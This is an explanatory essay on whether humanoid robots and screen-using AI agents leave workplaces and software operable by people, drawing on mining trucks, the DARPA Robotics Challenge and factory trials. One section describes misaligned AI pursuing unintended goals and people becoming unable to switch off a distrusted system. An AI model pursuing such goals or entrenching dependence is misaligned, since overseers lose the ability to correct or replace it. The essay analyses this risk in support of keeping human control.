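# Whether humanoid robots and computer-using agents keep the world operable by people

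## What it means for a system to be operable by people

A system is human-operable if people, with the staff, skills and access they actually have, could run it at an acceptable level without artificial intelligence (AI). This affects whether people could take back a job once machines do it. Some people expect that they could, because humanoid robots and software agents that click through ordinary screens can work in places and programs made for people. The owners of those places and programs may therefore have little reason to remove the human controls. Others doubt this and point to trucks without cabs, software that AI agents use without a screen, and workplaces laid out for machines alone.

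Mining companies have run driverless trucks for more than a decade, and two of these trucks show why it is hard to tell by looking whether people can operate a machine. In the Kalgoorlie Goldfields of Western Australia, six Komatsu HD1500 dump trucks haul material with nobody on board, though they still have cabs. The technology company EACON converted them from ordinary trucks by adding a drive-by-wire system, which lets software control the vehicle's main functions, according to HeavyQuip Magazine's *EACON Converts Komatsu HD1500 Fleet for Autonomous Mining Operations in Western Australia* (2026). The SKT145Ei, a battery-electric truck of the 90-tonne class that the Chinese manufacturer SANY launched in May 2026, has no cab. But SANY (2026) lists takeover by a person, on site or from a distance, among its modes, along with fully autonomous driving.

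If a fault, a cyberattack or a government order forced both mines to switch off the driving software, a driver at Kalgoorlie could climb into a cab with a steering wheel. The SANY truck has no cab, so someone would have to steer it from outside, through whatever sensors and radio links still worked. Equipment World describes a similar cabless truck from another Chinese maker, XCMG, whose sensors in remote mode send data over a 5G network to a remote cockpit. If the network went down too, that truck would stay where it was.

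But a cab keeps a truck operable by people only if there are drivers to use it. According to Komatsu's product page, *Autonomous haulage system*, one large truck running day and night needs five operators, while a whole autonomous fleet needs one controller per shift. The Kalgoorlie site plans to run its six trucks around the clock, which at that ratio would take thirty drivers if people drove them. A mine that had let its drivers go would have nobody to drive its trucks, even if they all had good cabs, while a mine with cabless trucks and a well-staffed remote control room might keep some of its rock moving.

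### Six conditions

Operability therefore belongs to a machine together with the people around it, at a particular time. It has six conditions, and all of them must hold:

- access: people can reach the controls;
- fit: the controls suit human bodies and senses;
- legibility: people can read the state the system is in;
- permission: people have the authority to act, from their employer and from the software;
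- staffing: enough trained people exist;
- pace: people can work as fast as the task requires.

A system that people can operate without AI may still use automation. Hardly any modern plant would run without automatic controllers, and people don't usually see a thermostat as a threat to human control. The line between AI and other automation is partly a convention. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other government bodies, counts some fixed-rule control programs as AI but aims its advice at machine learning, language models and AI agents. The narrower sense, which leaves out fixed-rule programs, is the useful one for judging whether people could manage without AI.

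Each of the six conditions can fail while the other five hold. For example, the owner of a pump room where only robots work might fill it with nitrogen to prevent fires. The valves have ordinary handwheels, the gauges face a window, and a trained crew stands outside with full authority and plenty of time. But the site keeps no breathing gear, so nobody can reach the wheels, and access fails. If the crew had breathing gear but the handwheels were replaced with fittings that only a robot's gripper can turn, the crew could reach the valves but not turn them, which is a failure of fit.

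Legibility failed in a mine incident described in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* from WorkSafe WA, Western Australia's safety regulator. A trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down, two driverless trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to recover them by hand. The operators thought the trucks were out of action, but the trucks were still connected and had halted only because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection. The trucks were in "exception mode", from which they could start again. When staff deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other got out of the way. The trucks had lights that showed their mode, but the operators had not looked at them. WorkSafe WA also lists poor understanding of the modes among the causes, so training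 was at fault too. But even a crew that knew every mode would have been in the same danger if the lights had not worked.

Reasonable safety rules can leave people without permission to operate a machine. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum (2015), advises mines to restrict certain functions to authorised staff, control entry to the areas where driverless machines work, and prevent unauthorised changes to the machines' settings. These are sensible precautions against accidents and sabotage. But if switching a truck to manual driving also requires a login that nobody on the night shift has, a skilled driver can't use the truck even when it is in working order.

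Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, came close to failing the staffing condition in March 2019, when attackers locked the files on thousands of its computers and demanded a ransom. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, reports that some plants switched to manual procedures and that retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back. This flattering account comes from Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, but it also reports that production lines stopped at some of the company's 170 plants. No AI was involved, but the case shows that staffing can fail while the other conditions hold. Without those retired workers, the company would still have had the machines, the paper forms and its managers' consent. CISA warns that relying on AI can cause operators to lose the skills to run equipment by hand,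 so the number of people who know how may shrink over time.

Having enough staff does not guarantee that people can keep pace, although adding workers often speeds up the work. Imagine a furnace that stays stable only while a learned controller adjusts the gas flow ten times a second. Even a full team of trained operators with every dial in reach could not run it by hand, because a person needs longer than a tenth of a second to see a needle move and turn a knob. Most work is more forgiving, and whether people can operate it depends on how much of a slowdown is acceptable. Halving output might be tolerable at a mine, which would lose revenue, but not at a hospital pharmacy, where patients could go without medicine they urgently need.

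### Systems that people watch, stop or fit into

A system is not operable by people just because somebody watches it, somebody can halt it, or it looks as if it were made for a person, though people often assume so.

A human-supervised system is one that a person watches. At Komatsu's proving ground in Arizona, the reporter for Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* (2018) sat in an office where operators followed the trucks on monitors, and found it "kind of boring", as the company intended. One Komatsu executive said a good operator could typically handle up to thirty trucks. Driving those trucks day and night would take 150 people by Komatsu's own ratio of five operators per truck, so the person at the monitors could not replace them. The supervisor may not be alert, either. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a classification of human-AI team failures,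 describes operators who become passive supervisors and lose the awareness they need to notice a fault or step in.

A human-stoppable system is one that a person can halt. Komatsu's autonomous truck system has emergency buttons in the control room, in every autonomous truck and in every staffed vehicle it tracks, any of which stops all the autonomous trucks at once. The Department of Mines and Petroleum advises that the system should also shut itself down to a safe condition when parts of it fail. Stopping the trucks protects the people in the pit, but it moves no ore, so being able to stop a mine is a much smaller power than being able to run it. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop. Norsk Hydro's spokesman told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to its heavy machinery could cause severe accidents.

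A human-shaped system has dimensions that suit a person, such as a seat at the right height, a door wide enough for shoulders, or a lever within arm's length. These are parts of the human interface, meaning the controls, displays, spaces and screens through which a person runs a machine or program. A system can be human-shaped without being operable by people, or operable without being human-shaped. A truck with a comfortable cab is human-shaped even if its steering wheel no longer steers it. The SANY truck is not human-shaped, yet people could operate it if the remote link worked and there were enough trained staff. EACON's AT150, another cabless truck, has no fixed front or rear, and EACON (2026) quotes its executive Elaine Jin on "removing the assumption that mining equipment must be designed around a driver".

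Remote control has its own weaknesses, however. *Track 8*, a collection of mining papers on safety and staffing, includes observations of people who ran loaders from a control room. The operators found it hard to keep the tyres from slipping because they could not see the road clearly, and on some days Wi-Fi dropouts kept them from working consistently. One said that manual mode gave more control. The legibility of a cabless truck therefore depends on the same cameras and network that provide access to it, so one failure can take away both.

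### Why it matters that people can take work back

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In many scenarios of this kind, people discover the problem only after they have handed over the work, and the remedy is to take the work back, which requires people who can do it. If a power company cannot supply electricity without a system it has come to distrust, its managers have a strong reason to leave the system on to avoid a blackout, so an off switch gives little protection. Replacing the system with a second AI system works if the fault belongs to one product, but it works badly if the replacement shares the flaw or if nobody can tell which system deserves trust.

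Some steps toward automation are also harder to reverse than to take. Komatsu told Equipment World that fitting an existing truck for autonomy takes one to three weeks. Preparing the site takes longer, and EACON's team spent more than five months on the one at Kalgoorlie. Going back means finding five drivers for every truck, and the Western Australian code requires a documented competence check before a worker starts. Reversal is harder still if the truck was built without a cab. People can also lose the ability to operate a system without anyone deciding to give it up, as staff retire and skills fade. This is one route to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, a slow shift of influence from people to AI systems. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position* that AI safety research has neglected this kind of dependence, which they call "AI lock-in", and that societies should deal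 with it before it becomes irreversible. They rely on scenarios in which outages and geopolitical conflict make the damage worse, and they don't measure how far the process has gone. The dependence they describe would make it just as hard to stop using a misaligned system.

### Robots, agents and the interfaces they use

Whether controls built for people survive depends partly on how the machines that take over the work connect to it. A humanoid robot has roughly human size, arms and reach, stands on legs or wheels, and is meant for many tasks. A conventional factory robot is an arm bolted to the floor and programmed for one job, often behind a fence. The case for the humanoid is that it could use a workplace's existing doors, shelves, handles and tools, so the owner would not need to rebuild.

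A computer-using agent is an AI system that similarly runs programs through their ordinary screens. Its model receives an image of the display, chooses an action such as a click or a few keystrokes, receives an image of the result, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. The agent can therefore use an old accounting program that has only windows and buttons, and the clerk who used the program before could still use it.

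Programs have long been able to call each other directly, with no screen in between, through an application programming interface, or API. An API is a set of commands with fixed names and formats. A travel website, for example, can use one to fetch seat prices from an airline's computers. The people who work with these commands are normally software developers.

An agent interface is designed to let AI agents use a program. Like an API, it has structured commands and replies instead of pages and buttons, and it usually includes a written description of each command so that the model can work out which to use. Many agent interfaces are built on an existing API. A program can have a screen, an API and an agent interface at once, so a clerk and an agent can do the same job in different ways. If the owner removes the screen, the program fails the condition of fit for everyone who does not write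 code, even if they know the work.

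## The argument that general-purpose machines preserve human interfaces

The view that automation will leave human interfaces in place, so that people could go back to them, rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Machines can do the work through the spaces, tools and screens that people use now.
2. Reusing these stays cheaper than rebuilding, so owners keep them.
3. People can still use what owners keep for the machines.
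4. People could therefore take the work back.

Each step relies on the ones before it, so modest doubts add up. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the conclusion only about 40%. Even if the argument fails, people might still be able to take work back from machines for another reason, such as a law that requires manual controls.

Robot makers, software companies and investors often argue for the first two steps, because both are reasons to buy. Most of them leave out the other two, which do little to sell a robot.

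### Step 1: machines can work where people work

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran from 2012 to 2015, was an early public test of the first step. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2013), DARPA set it up after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan to develop technology that would let people intervene in a disaster without facing its dangers themselves. Gill Pratt, who managed the program, pointed out that a disaster catastrophic for people will probably happen in a place people built for themselves. Robohub's *DARPA’s Virtual Robotics Challenge a practical step forward on the long road* uses this point to argue for a humanoid, which could move around such a place and use the tools there.

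In its call for proposals, DARPA (2012) planned eight tasks for each robot: driving a utility vehicle to the site, crossing rubble, clearing debris from an entrance, opening a door, climbing an industrial ladder and crossing a walkway, breaking through a concrete panel with a power tool, closing a valve near a leaking pipe, and replacing a part such as a cooling pump. DARPA wanted ordinary equipment. Teams could not modify the vehicle to help the robot get in or out, and the robot had to work the steering, throttle, brakes and ignition. The door and its handle would be standard commercial products. DARPA expected that a person would need two hands to close the valve and both arms and legs to climb the ladder.

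Robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge did not have to look like people, as long as they were compatible with human operators, environments and tools. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed RoboSimian, an ape-inspired robot with four limbs that could each walk or grip, according to DARPA's *Innovation in Human-supervised Robotic Technology*. It came fifth in the finals. The first step of the argument depends on whether a machine can turn the existing valve, and a non-humanoid robot may do that as well as a humanoid.

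The finals took place in Pomona, California, in June 2015. The US Defense Department's report, *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), describes 23 teams competing for $3.5 million in prizes, with an hour to complete eight tasks on onboard power. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov and colleagues, 2018) lists the tasks as driving, getting out of the vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall, a surprise task with a plug or a switch, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. The ladder and the pump from the 2012 tasks had been dropped. People supervised the robots from a distance, and DARPA deliberately degraded the communications link so that teams would let the robots do more by themselves.

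Three teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST, a South Korean university, won the $2 million first prize with its robot DRC-Hubo, which finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Tartan Rescue, from Carnegie Mellon University, took 55 minutes and 15 seconds. The middle-ranked team scored four points out of eight, and four teams scored none. DRC-Hubo, a humanoid, could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it faster and steadier, according to Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*.

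These results support the first step only weakly. Some robots could use doors, valves and a vehicle designed for people, but slowly. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* quotes Pratt's estimate that a person could do the eight tasks in five minutes, which would make the winner about nine times slower. That speed might be acceptable in a reactor building that nobody can enter, but a warehouse manager can compare the robot with a worker. The competition also offers no evidence for the second step, because nobody can rebuild a wrecked power station to suit a robot before sending it in, whereas the owner of a working factory can choose whether to change the building.

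Companies now make the same case for ordinary workplaces. *Responsible Humanoids*, by the robotics researchers Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026), summarises three arguments for building humanoids: that a human-like form is the most efficient for doing human jobs in human workplaces, that humanoids are general-purpose and can do whatever people can, and that they open the next stage of the global AI race. The paper questions this reasoning and finds few existing uses for humanoids. One of the rare specific examples is bin handling by Agility Robotics' machines.

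In software, *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that computer-using agents can work with any program that people use, including older business software that has no API or only a restricted one. Before such agents, a person had to operate those programs in the middle of otherwise automated work. Li (2026), chief executive of Simular, a start-up that builds a computer-using agent, makes a similar point in *The Case for GUI Agents* (a GUI, or graphical user interface, is the windows, buttons and menus of an ordinary program). Some companies offer no API because they want to keep their data to themselves, and an agent that can read the screen and click can get around this.

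The first step would be in doubt if robots and agents failed at ordinary work in places and programs that nobody had adapted for them. Success would be weaker evidence for it if the owner first had to mark the floor, buy special containers or simplify the screen. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for robotics, describes humanoids as a "drop-in alternative" to costly remodelling, but only if they can move with human-level agility.

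### Step 2: reuse stays cheaper than rebuilding

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, used the second step in a sales pitch at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2025. He said that robots on tracks and wheels need special environments, while AI agents, self-driving cars and humanoid robots need no "greenfields", meaning sites built from scratch. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO* (2025) quotes him as saying that companies could deploy these three "in exactly the world that we've built for ourselves".

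Agility Robotics contrasts Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, with autonomous forklifts, which need a warehouse designed or refitted for them. In *Human-Centric Robotics*, the company argues that robots should adapt to places that people designed for themselves, "instead of the other way around". Zhou and colleagues argue that agents likewise fit into a company's existing work without a major overhaul of its computer systems.

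These advocates have products or investments to promote, but the saving can still be real. Their sales pitch works if reusing human interfaces is cheaper on the day of purchase. But people can take the work back years later only if reuse stays cheaper through every refit and replacement until then. Huang argued that companies don't need greenfield sites, but they might still build them when they plan a new factory.

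RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological change, gives four reasons for choosing humanoids in *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026): they fit existing places, they can learn from recordings of people, a software update can switch one body between jobs, and people find the shape familiar. But it expects their advantage to last only through the first phase of the shift to robots, "roughly the next decade", or until around 2036. Once robots are plentiful and AI is mature, it says, specialised machines may make sense again for many uses. It adds that even today wheels may be cheaper than legs in a flat, single-storey warehouse.

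One of its four reasons also weakens with time. RethinkX itself explains that human recordings are especially useful now because the AI that drives robots is immature and needs a lot of data. A more capable system might learn to control a body unlike ours. Many buildings last far longer than ten years, so human-sized doorways will probably outlive the first generation of humanoids. Owners usually replace tools, vehicles and programs sooner, and each time they can choose to leave out the human controls. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* goes further, treating humanoids as "transition labor" until engineers redesign the factory.

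The history of the car also weakens the second step. Societies paid for roads, car parks and petrol stations because cars were useful enough. XMAQUINA's *Why Humanoids?*, an undated web page in favour of humanoids, argues that this took decades and enormous resources, so nobody should want to repeat it for a strangely shaped robot. Self-driving cars can use existing roads today, as Huang noted, because people spent more than a century building them. If robots turn out to be as valuable as their makers hope, companies may find the money to rebuild for them too.

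The advocates concede that the screen is often not the best way for agents to use software. Li grants that coding agents, which work through text commands and APIs, can handle about 80% of common tasks, and he recommends using the screen only when a task demands it. Zhou and colleagues say companies told them that agents reading a page's underlying code are often faster and more accurate than agents working from images of it. They also ask whether agents should copy the way people work or redesign it from scratch.

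Li still expects screens to survive, because programs will need them as long as they interact with people, and because new screens will multiply as apps become easier to build. His first reason depends on human users, so it doesn't show that screens would survive if only agents used them. If an insurance company handed all its claims processing to agents and no employee opened the claims program any more, that reason would no longer apply, and the company could drop the screen as soon as the agents had another way to use the program.

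The second step would be less plausible if owners who could use capable humanoids or agents still chose equipment without human controls because it costs less over its working life. Choices at new sites would be the strongest evidence, because owners there have no existing equipment to keep. Cabless mining trucks from SANY and EACON already fit this pattern. They are weak evidence about hospitals or accounts offices, where the costs may be very different.

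### Step 3: people can use what owners keep

XMAQUINA argues explicitly for the third and fourth steps under the heading "Humans Can Replace Humanoids". It says that if a robot breaks down or loses power, workers can step in with "the same tools and workflows". This extends the first step naturally, since if a robot uses an ordinary screwdriver at an ordinary bench, a person should be able to pick it up.

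Other advocates do not take the argument this far. Zhou and colleagues, like Li, argue that agents can use software made for people, but they do not argue that clerks could later take the work back. For software, the last two steps are therefore inferences from their sales argument. RethinkX describes a future that counts against the argument, comparing the arrival of humanoids with the replacement of working horses by cars and concluding that this time "we humans are the horses".

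The third step is weaker than it looks, because a machine that can use what people use may also tolerate conditions that people can't, such as the nitrogen in the pump room. A warehouse owner could likewise keep shelves, trolleys and doors designed for people, but make the building unsafe for them to work in by turning off the heating and most of the lights and removing the alarm bells, handrails and printed labels.

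The same could happen to a program. An agent that clicks through an accounting system needs the buttons to stay in place, but has little use for a training manual or a readable summary of what it did last month. The company might also give the agent the only account that can approve payments, and a clerk would then be locked out like the truck driver without a login.

So the third step fails if owners let the conditions around the controls decay while machines keep using the controls. Counting steering wheels and screens would not reveal this. Better evidence would be what owners change after the machines arrive, such as the lighting, safety equipment, labels and list of people who can log in.

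### Step 4: people could take the work back

XMAQUINA's promise that workers can step in depends on their having "stayed actively involved in the process", sharing the work with the robots and keeping their skills. That condition is sensible, but on the same page XMAQUINA gives companies reasons to break it by recommending humanoids for night shifts and for jobs where workers are scarce or unavailable. A factory that uses robots every night because it cannot find people for those shifts has no night crew to step in when the robots stop.

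Its own example shows how the condition could erode. On a production line with four workers, a humanoid first fills in for one who is off sick, and as trust grows the company adds more robots to cover labour shortages. While three people still work on the line, they can probably cover for one broken robot. But if robots gradually take over all four places, the workers will get less and less practice, and eventually there may be nobody on the line to take over.

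The economic case for the machines also weakens the argument. Zhou and colleagues describe the main opportunity for AI start-ups as automating work and "capturing labor spend", which means earning some of the money that companies now pay their workers. A company that keeps a full team of trained workers in reserve gives up much of that saving. The customer's reason for buying the robot in the second step is therefore also a reason to let go of the workers the fourth step depends on.

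XMAQUINA imagines one robot malfunctioning or a power cut at a single site. People might instead want to take work back because they had stopped trusting the AI system that runs every robot in a company, or in many companies. A warehouse can cover for one broken machine with workers from the next aisle. If a fault in shared software forced all of a country's warehouses to stop their robots in the same week, they would all need extra workers at once.

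XMAQUINA also suggests that a person could control a humanoid remotely, seeing through its cameras and moving its limbs. This would let them work in a place too dangerous to enter, much as the operators in DARPA's challenge directed their robots from outside the course. As with the cabless trucks, remote control depends on a working machine and radio link, so it would not help in the power cut that XMAQUINA describes, or if attackers had taken control of the robots.

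A realistic drill would be the most direct test of the fourth step. A company would switch off its robots or agents with little warning and see whether its existing staff could keep the work going at an acceptable level. Real outages provide similar evidence. If crews regularly failed despite having working controls, the fourth step would be false even where the first three held.

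## Humanoid robots in workplaces built for people

Factories are a harder test than the DARPA finals of the argument's first step, that machines can work where people work. Each robot in the finals had an hour on the course, while a factory robot has to repeat one job for months. BMW and a Chinese bearing maker have both used humanoids on production lines, and their experience shows how well the robots worked and what had to change around them.

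### Sheet metal at BMW

In 2025 BMW used Figure 02, a two-legged humanoid from the Californian company Figure AI, in the body shop of its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Robot arms there weld together the metal shell of the car. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, a worker doing the job takes sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and lays them on a fixture that holds them for welding. The humanoid took over this loading. It put three parts on the fixture in each cycle and had two seconds to place them to within 5 millimetres.

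BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) reports that over ten months the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, took some 1.2 million steps and helped build more than 30,000 X3 cars. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, so 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of working days.

These totals are evidence that the robot lasted, but they don't measure how well it worked. Figure lists three requirements or goals, but doesn't report the rates it achieved: a cycle of 84 seconds with 37 seconds for loading, all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. Loading 90,000 parts three at a time takes 30,000 cycles, which over 1,250 hours averages one every 150 seconds, much slower than the 84-second cycle. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line, so it could have been faster than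 this average. Figure says there were few hardware failures and that the forearm caused the most, because it had to fit motors and wiring and manage heat in a small space.

BMW lists two changes to the building: more barriers and partitions, and better 5G coverage in the hall. Neither changed the racks or the fixture, so the robot seems to have used roughly what a worker would use. But BMW had picked an unusually easy place to start. According to BMW Group's press release on the project, the company chose the body shop because it was already highly automated. Driverless transport robots bring nearly all the material to the line, and the staff were used to working around new machines. The company also had to involve its IT, safety, process and logistics teams early. The Spartanburg result supports the first step for one repetitive job in a hall that BMW had already partly arranged for machines.

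BMW's next projects move further from that starting point. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes a new job at Spartanburg for the successor model, Figure 03. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to sort them into a trolley in the order assembly workers will need them. At its Leipzig plant in Germany, BMW is trying out AEON, a 1.65-metre wheeled humanoid from the technology company Hexagon. BMW says its teams there will test how workstations can be adapted, which is a more modest promise than having the robot use the factory as it is.

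### Bearings at ZhaoFeng

ZhaoFeng Mechanical makes wheel-hub bearings for cars. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, by a writer from the industry analysis service CLS Marketwatch, the company has 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics loading more than ten types of part at 15 workstations. Most of the adaptation was to the robots rather than the workplace. At first their hands could not hold the parts steadily, and fixing this took about 15,000 training grasps and repeated changes to grip force and software. Success rates above 95% are feasible in a laboratory, but oil on the floor, people walking past and changing light made the workshop harder. The robots got above 98% only after training on data from the production line.

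That is better evidence for the first step than BMW's, since the robots learned to cope with an ordinary, dirty workshop. But the skill was narrow, as the training only taught them to grip parts with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres. At a success rate of 98%, up to 1,200 of the 60,000 parts they handled in their first year went wrong in some way, and a person or machine had to correct each one.

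They were also slow. A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, against about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. ZhaoFeng accepts this partly because smaller factories often switch products. A fixed arm can't adapt directly when the tools change, so people still do most of the loading by hand. The robots also logged only about 1,000 hours in the year. If that is the total for all of them, each worked about 70 hours, less than two weeks of a full-time job.

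The robots' slowness matters less to the factory owner than it seems, and it would make it easier for people to take the work back. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research institute Epoch AI, finds that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but that a robot working 20 hours a day makes up for much of this. At ZhaoFeng's speeds, a Kuavo running 20 hours a day would do about as much as one skilled worker in an eight-hour shift, so one worker could replace one robot. ZhaoFeng wants to cut the loading time to 15 seconds, and a robot that managed this for 20 hours a day would do the work of two and a half people. A person could still match the robot's pace at each station, but the company would need many more trained people to return to human labor.

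### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Both factories trained their robots for particular stations. In a February 2026 review, Rivière and Denain call the lack of transfer the main bottleneck. They write that a robot that does a task in one place usually needs more training to do it elsewhere, and that most demonstrations don't test this. If a robot needs months of preparation for each new room, the claim that it fits a world built for people is much weaker.

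In September 2026 Figure reported that it had tested robots running its new control model, Helix 2.5, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model had learned the three tasks elsewhere. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. The robots used each household's own sofas, beds and folding surfaces, and none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for these tasks. Figure fixed the model in advance and did not adjust it between homes. A robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket within a minute per toy, or fold each towel within three minutes so that its corners met to within an inch. Partial success counted as failure, and so did any run in which a person stepped in for safety.

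Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. Figure also tested an otherwise identical model that had not first trained on Index, the company's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That model succeeded about 9% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that training on videos of people helps a robot in places it has never seen.

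Figure ran the trial, chose the tasks and published the results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have not been independently peer-reviewed. Even by Figure's account, 44% of the attempts failed. A household might tolerate that failure rate, but a factory could not. For the first step, though, it matters more that nobody rearranged the 30 homes. Market Business News reports that a competitor, 1X, plans to sell its NEO home robot with only basic autonomy and let owners book a remote human expert for harder chores, so people outside the home would still do part of the work.

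### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that much human work takes more dexterity than handling toys, towels and bedding, and that robots trained as they are now will not learn to do it. He starts from the advocates' promise that humanoids will step into existing jobs without anyone changing how the work is done, which would require hands about as good as human hands. When he wrote in 2025, Figure and Tesla planned to reach that level mainly by training on videos of people at work.

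Brooks thinks the companies have drawn the wrong lesson from earlier successes in machine learning. Systems that recognise speech, label images or write text learn from huge amounts of data, but engineers first put that data into a form suited to the task. For example, they split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. People depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

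Rodney Brooks concludes that cameras alone record too little of what hands do, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company, Robust.AI, builds wheeled warehouse robots and has pitched to investors who prefer humanoids, so he has a stake in the question too.

One commenter on Brooks's essay objected that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires, and that without touch nobody can find the right object in a bag by feel. Another commenter suggested that robots could use other signals, such as infrared or ultrasound, in place of skin. Brooks accepted that this might work, because his argument is against relying on ordinary cameras alone.

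A third reader compared the dispute with the old belief that a machine could never learn language from text alone, without contact with the things words refer to. Language models proved much more fluent than those sceptics expected, so perhaps enough video would teach robots to use their hands. The reader doubted that anyone could collect enough, but that doubt is weaker now, since Леви reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. If Brooks is right, though, more video will not supply the missing sense.

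Robot makers have begun to add touch sensing. Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that touch sensors and palm cameras let its Figure 03 robot pick out single pills and dispense precise amounts from a syringe. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL claims its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability. If independent tests confirmed this across several kinds of connector, Brooks's ten-year estimate would look too pessimistic. But the tests would refute his argument about touch only if the robots had learned from cameras alone.

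The home trials don't settle the dispute. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimated that robots trained from demonstrations work to within one to three centimetres, and that this is good enough for towels and T-shirts because the robot can see how it is holding them. Figure's tolerance for towel corners is one inch (2.5 centimetres), which is within that range. A fairer test would be a job such as finding a dropped screw behind a panel, where the robot can't see its fingers.

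Even with better training, hands may limit humanoid robots for some time. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, but Ludovic Righetti, a robotics researcher at New York University, says they can't match its sensitivity. People can find a single grain of sand by touch. Until robot hands become more sensitive, factories will tend to give robots the jobs that need the least sensitivity and leave the rest to people. This reason for keeping people in those jobs would disappear if the hands improved.

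### Falls and fences

Two-legged robots can also fall on people. Brooks explains that human legs are springy and do much of the work of walking passively, while today's humanoids are stiff and stay upright using strong motors that push hard whenever the robot starts to tip. If the robot falls anyway, its legs still carry that energy and can swing into whatever is nearby. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and by Brooks's reckoning needs eight times the energy to correct a stumble. It also topples from twice the height, so a simple fall releases about sixteen times as much energy. Small humanoids that seem harmless at trade fairs are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous full-sized ones are. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a walking full-sized humanoid, and says he has not dared go near one since he stood too close to one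 of Agility Robotics' Digits when it fell a few years ago.

Falls also make it risky to stop a robot the usual way, by cutting its power. An arm bolted to the floor normally stops where it is when it loses power, but a balancing robot collapses. An emergency stop button may therefore cause a heavy robot to fall on the person who pressed it, unless the robot can sit or kneel first.

The standard safeguard is to keep people away from the robots. A reader who appears to work on Digit told Brooks that regulators and factories already accept robots in cells, physically separated from human coworkers, and that a humanoid in a cell is no different. The reader said that work was under way to extend industrial robot safety standards to humanoids and that a robot safe enough to leave the cell was about 24 months off. Brooks doubted the schedule. He said that approval is difficult even for wheeled robots,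 and he does not expect walking humanoids to be certified for areas shared with people until somebody builds a much safer kind of leg. The barriers at Spartanburg are consistent with the practice of separating people from robots, although BMW does not say how far they kept people from the robot.

A room can therefore keep human-sized doors, racks and tools even when people are not allowed to use it. Suppose BMW or another carmaker put ten humanoids behind a fence to load ten fixtures. Every fixture would still be at the right height for a worker, but none would meet the condition of access while the robots were running. If one robot broke down, a worker could not take its place while the others were running, because one of them might fall on the worker. The owner would have to stop the whole cell or wait for a spare robot, and so would not have the easy substitution that XMAQUINA promises.

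A fence is still among the easiest obstacles to remove. If the owner wanted people to take over all the work, staff could switch off the robots, open the gate and walk in. The pump room full of nitrogen would be much harder to return to human use. The larger risk is that the owner later stops maintaining a space that people no longer enter. Rivière and Denain note that robots don't need lighting or climate control. They describe Vulcan, a robot arm that Amazon uses to pick and store items in a zone without people. Vulcan requests human help with items it can't handle, so Amazon has to keep some way for people to assist it, but that need shrinks as the robot improves. Some factories go further and are designed from the start to run in the dark.

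Brooks thinks separation defeats the purpose of a humanoid, because if it can't share a space with people, the owner might as well buy a special-purpose machine. On this view, a safer humanoid would protect workers from injury and also let them keep working in the same room, where they could notice when the lights failed or the labels peeled off.

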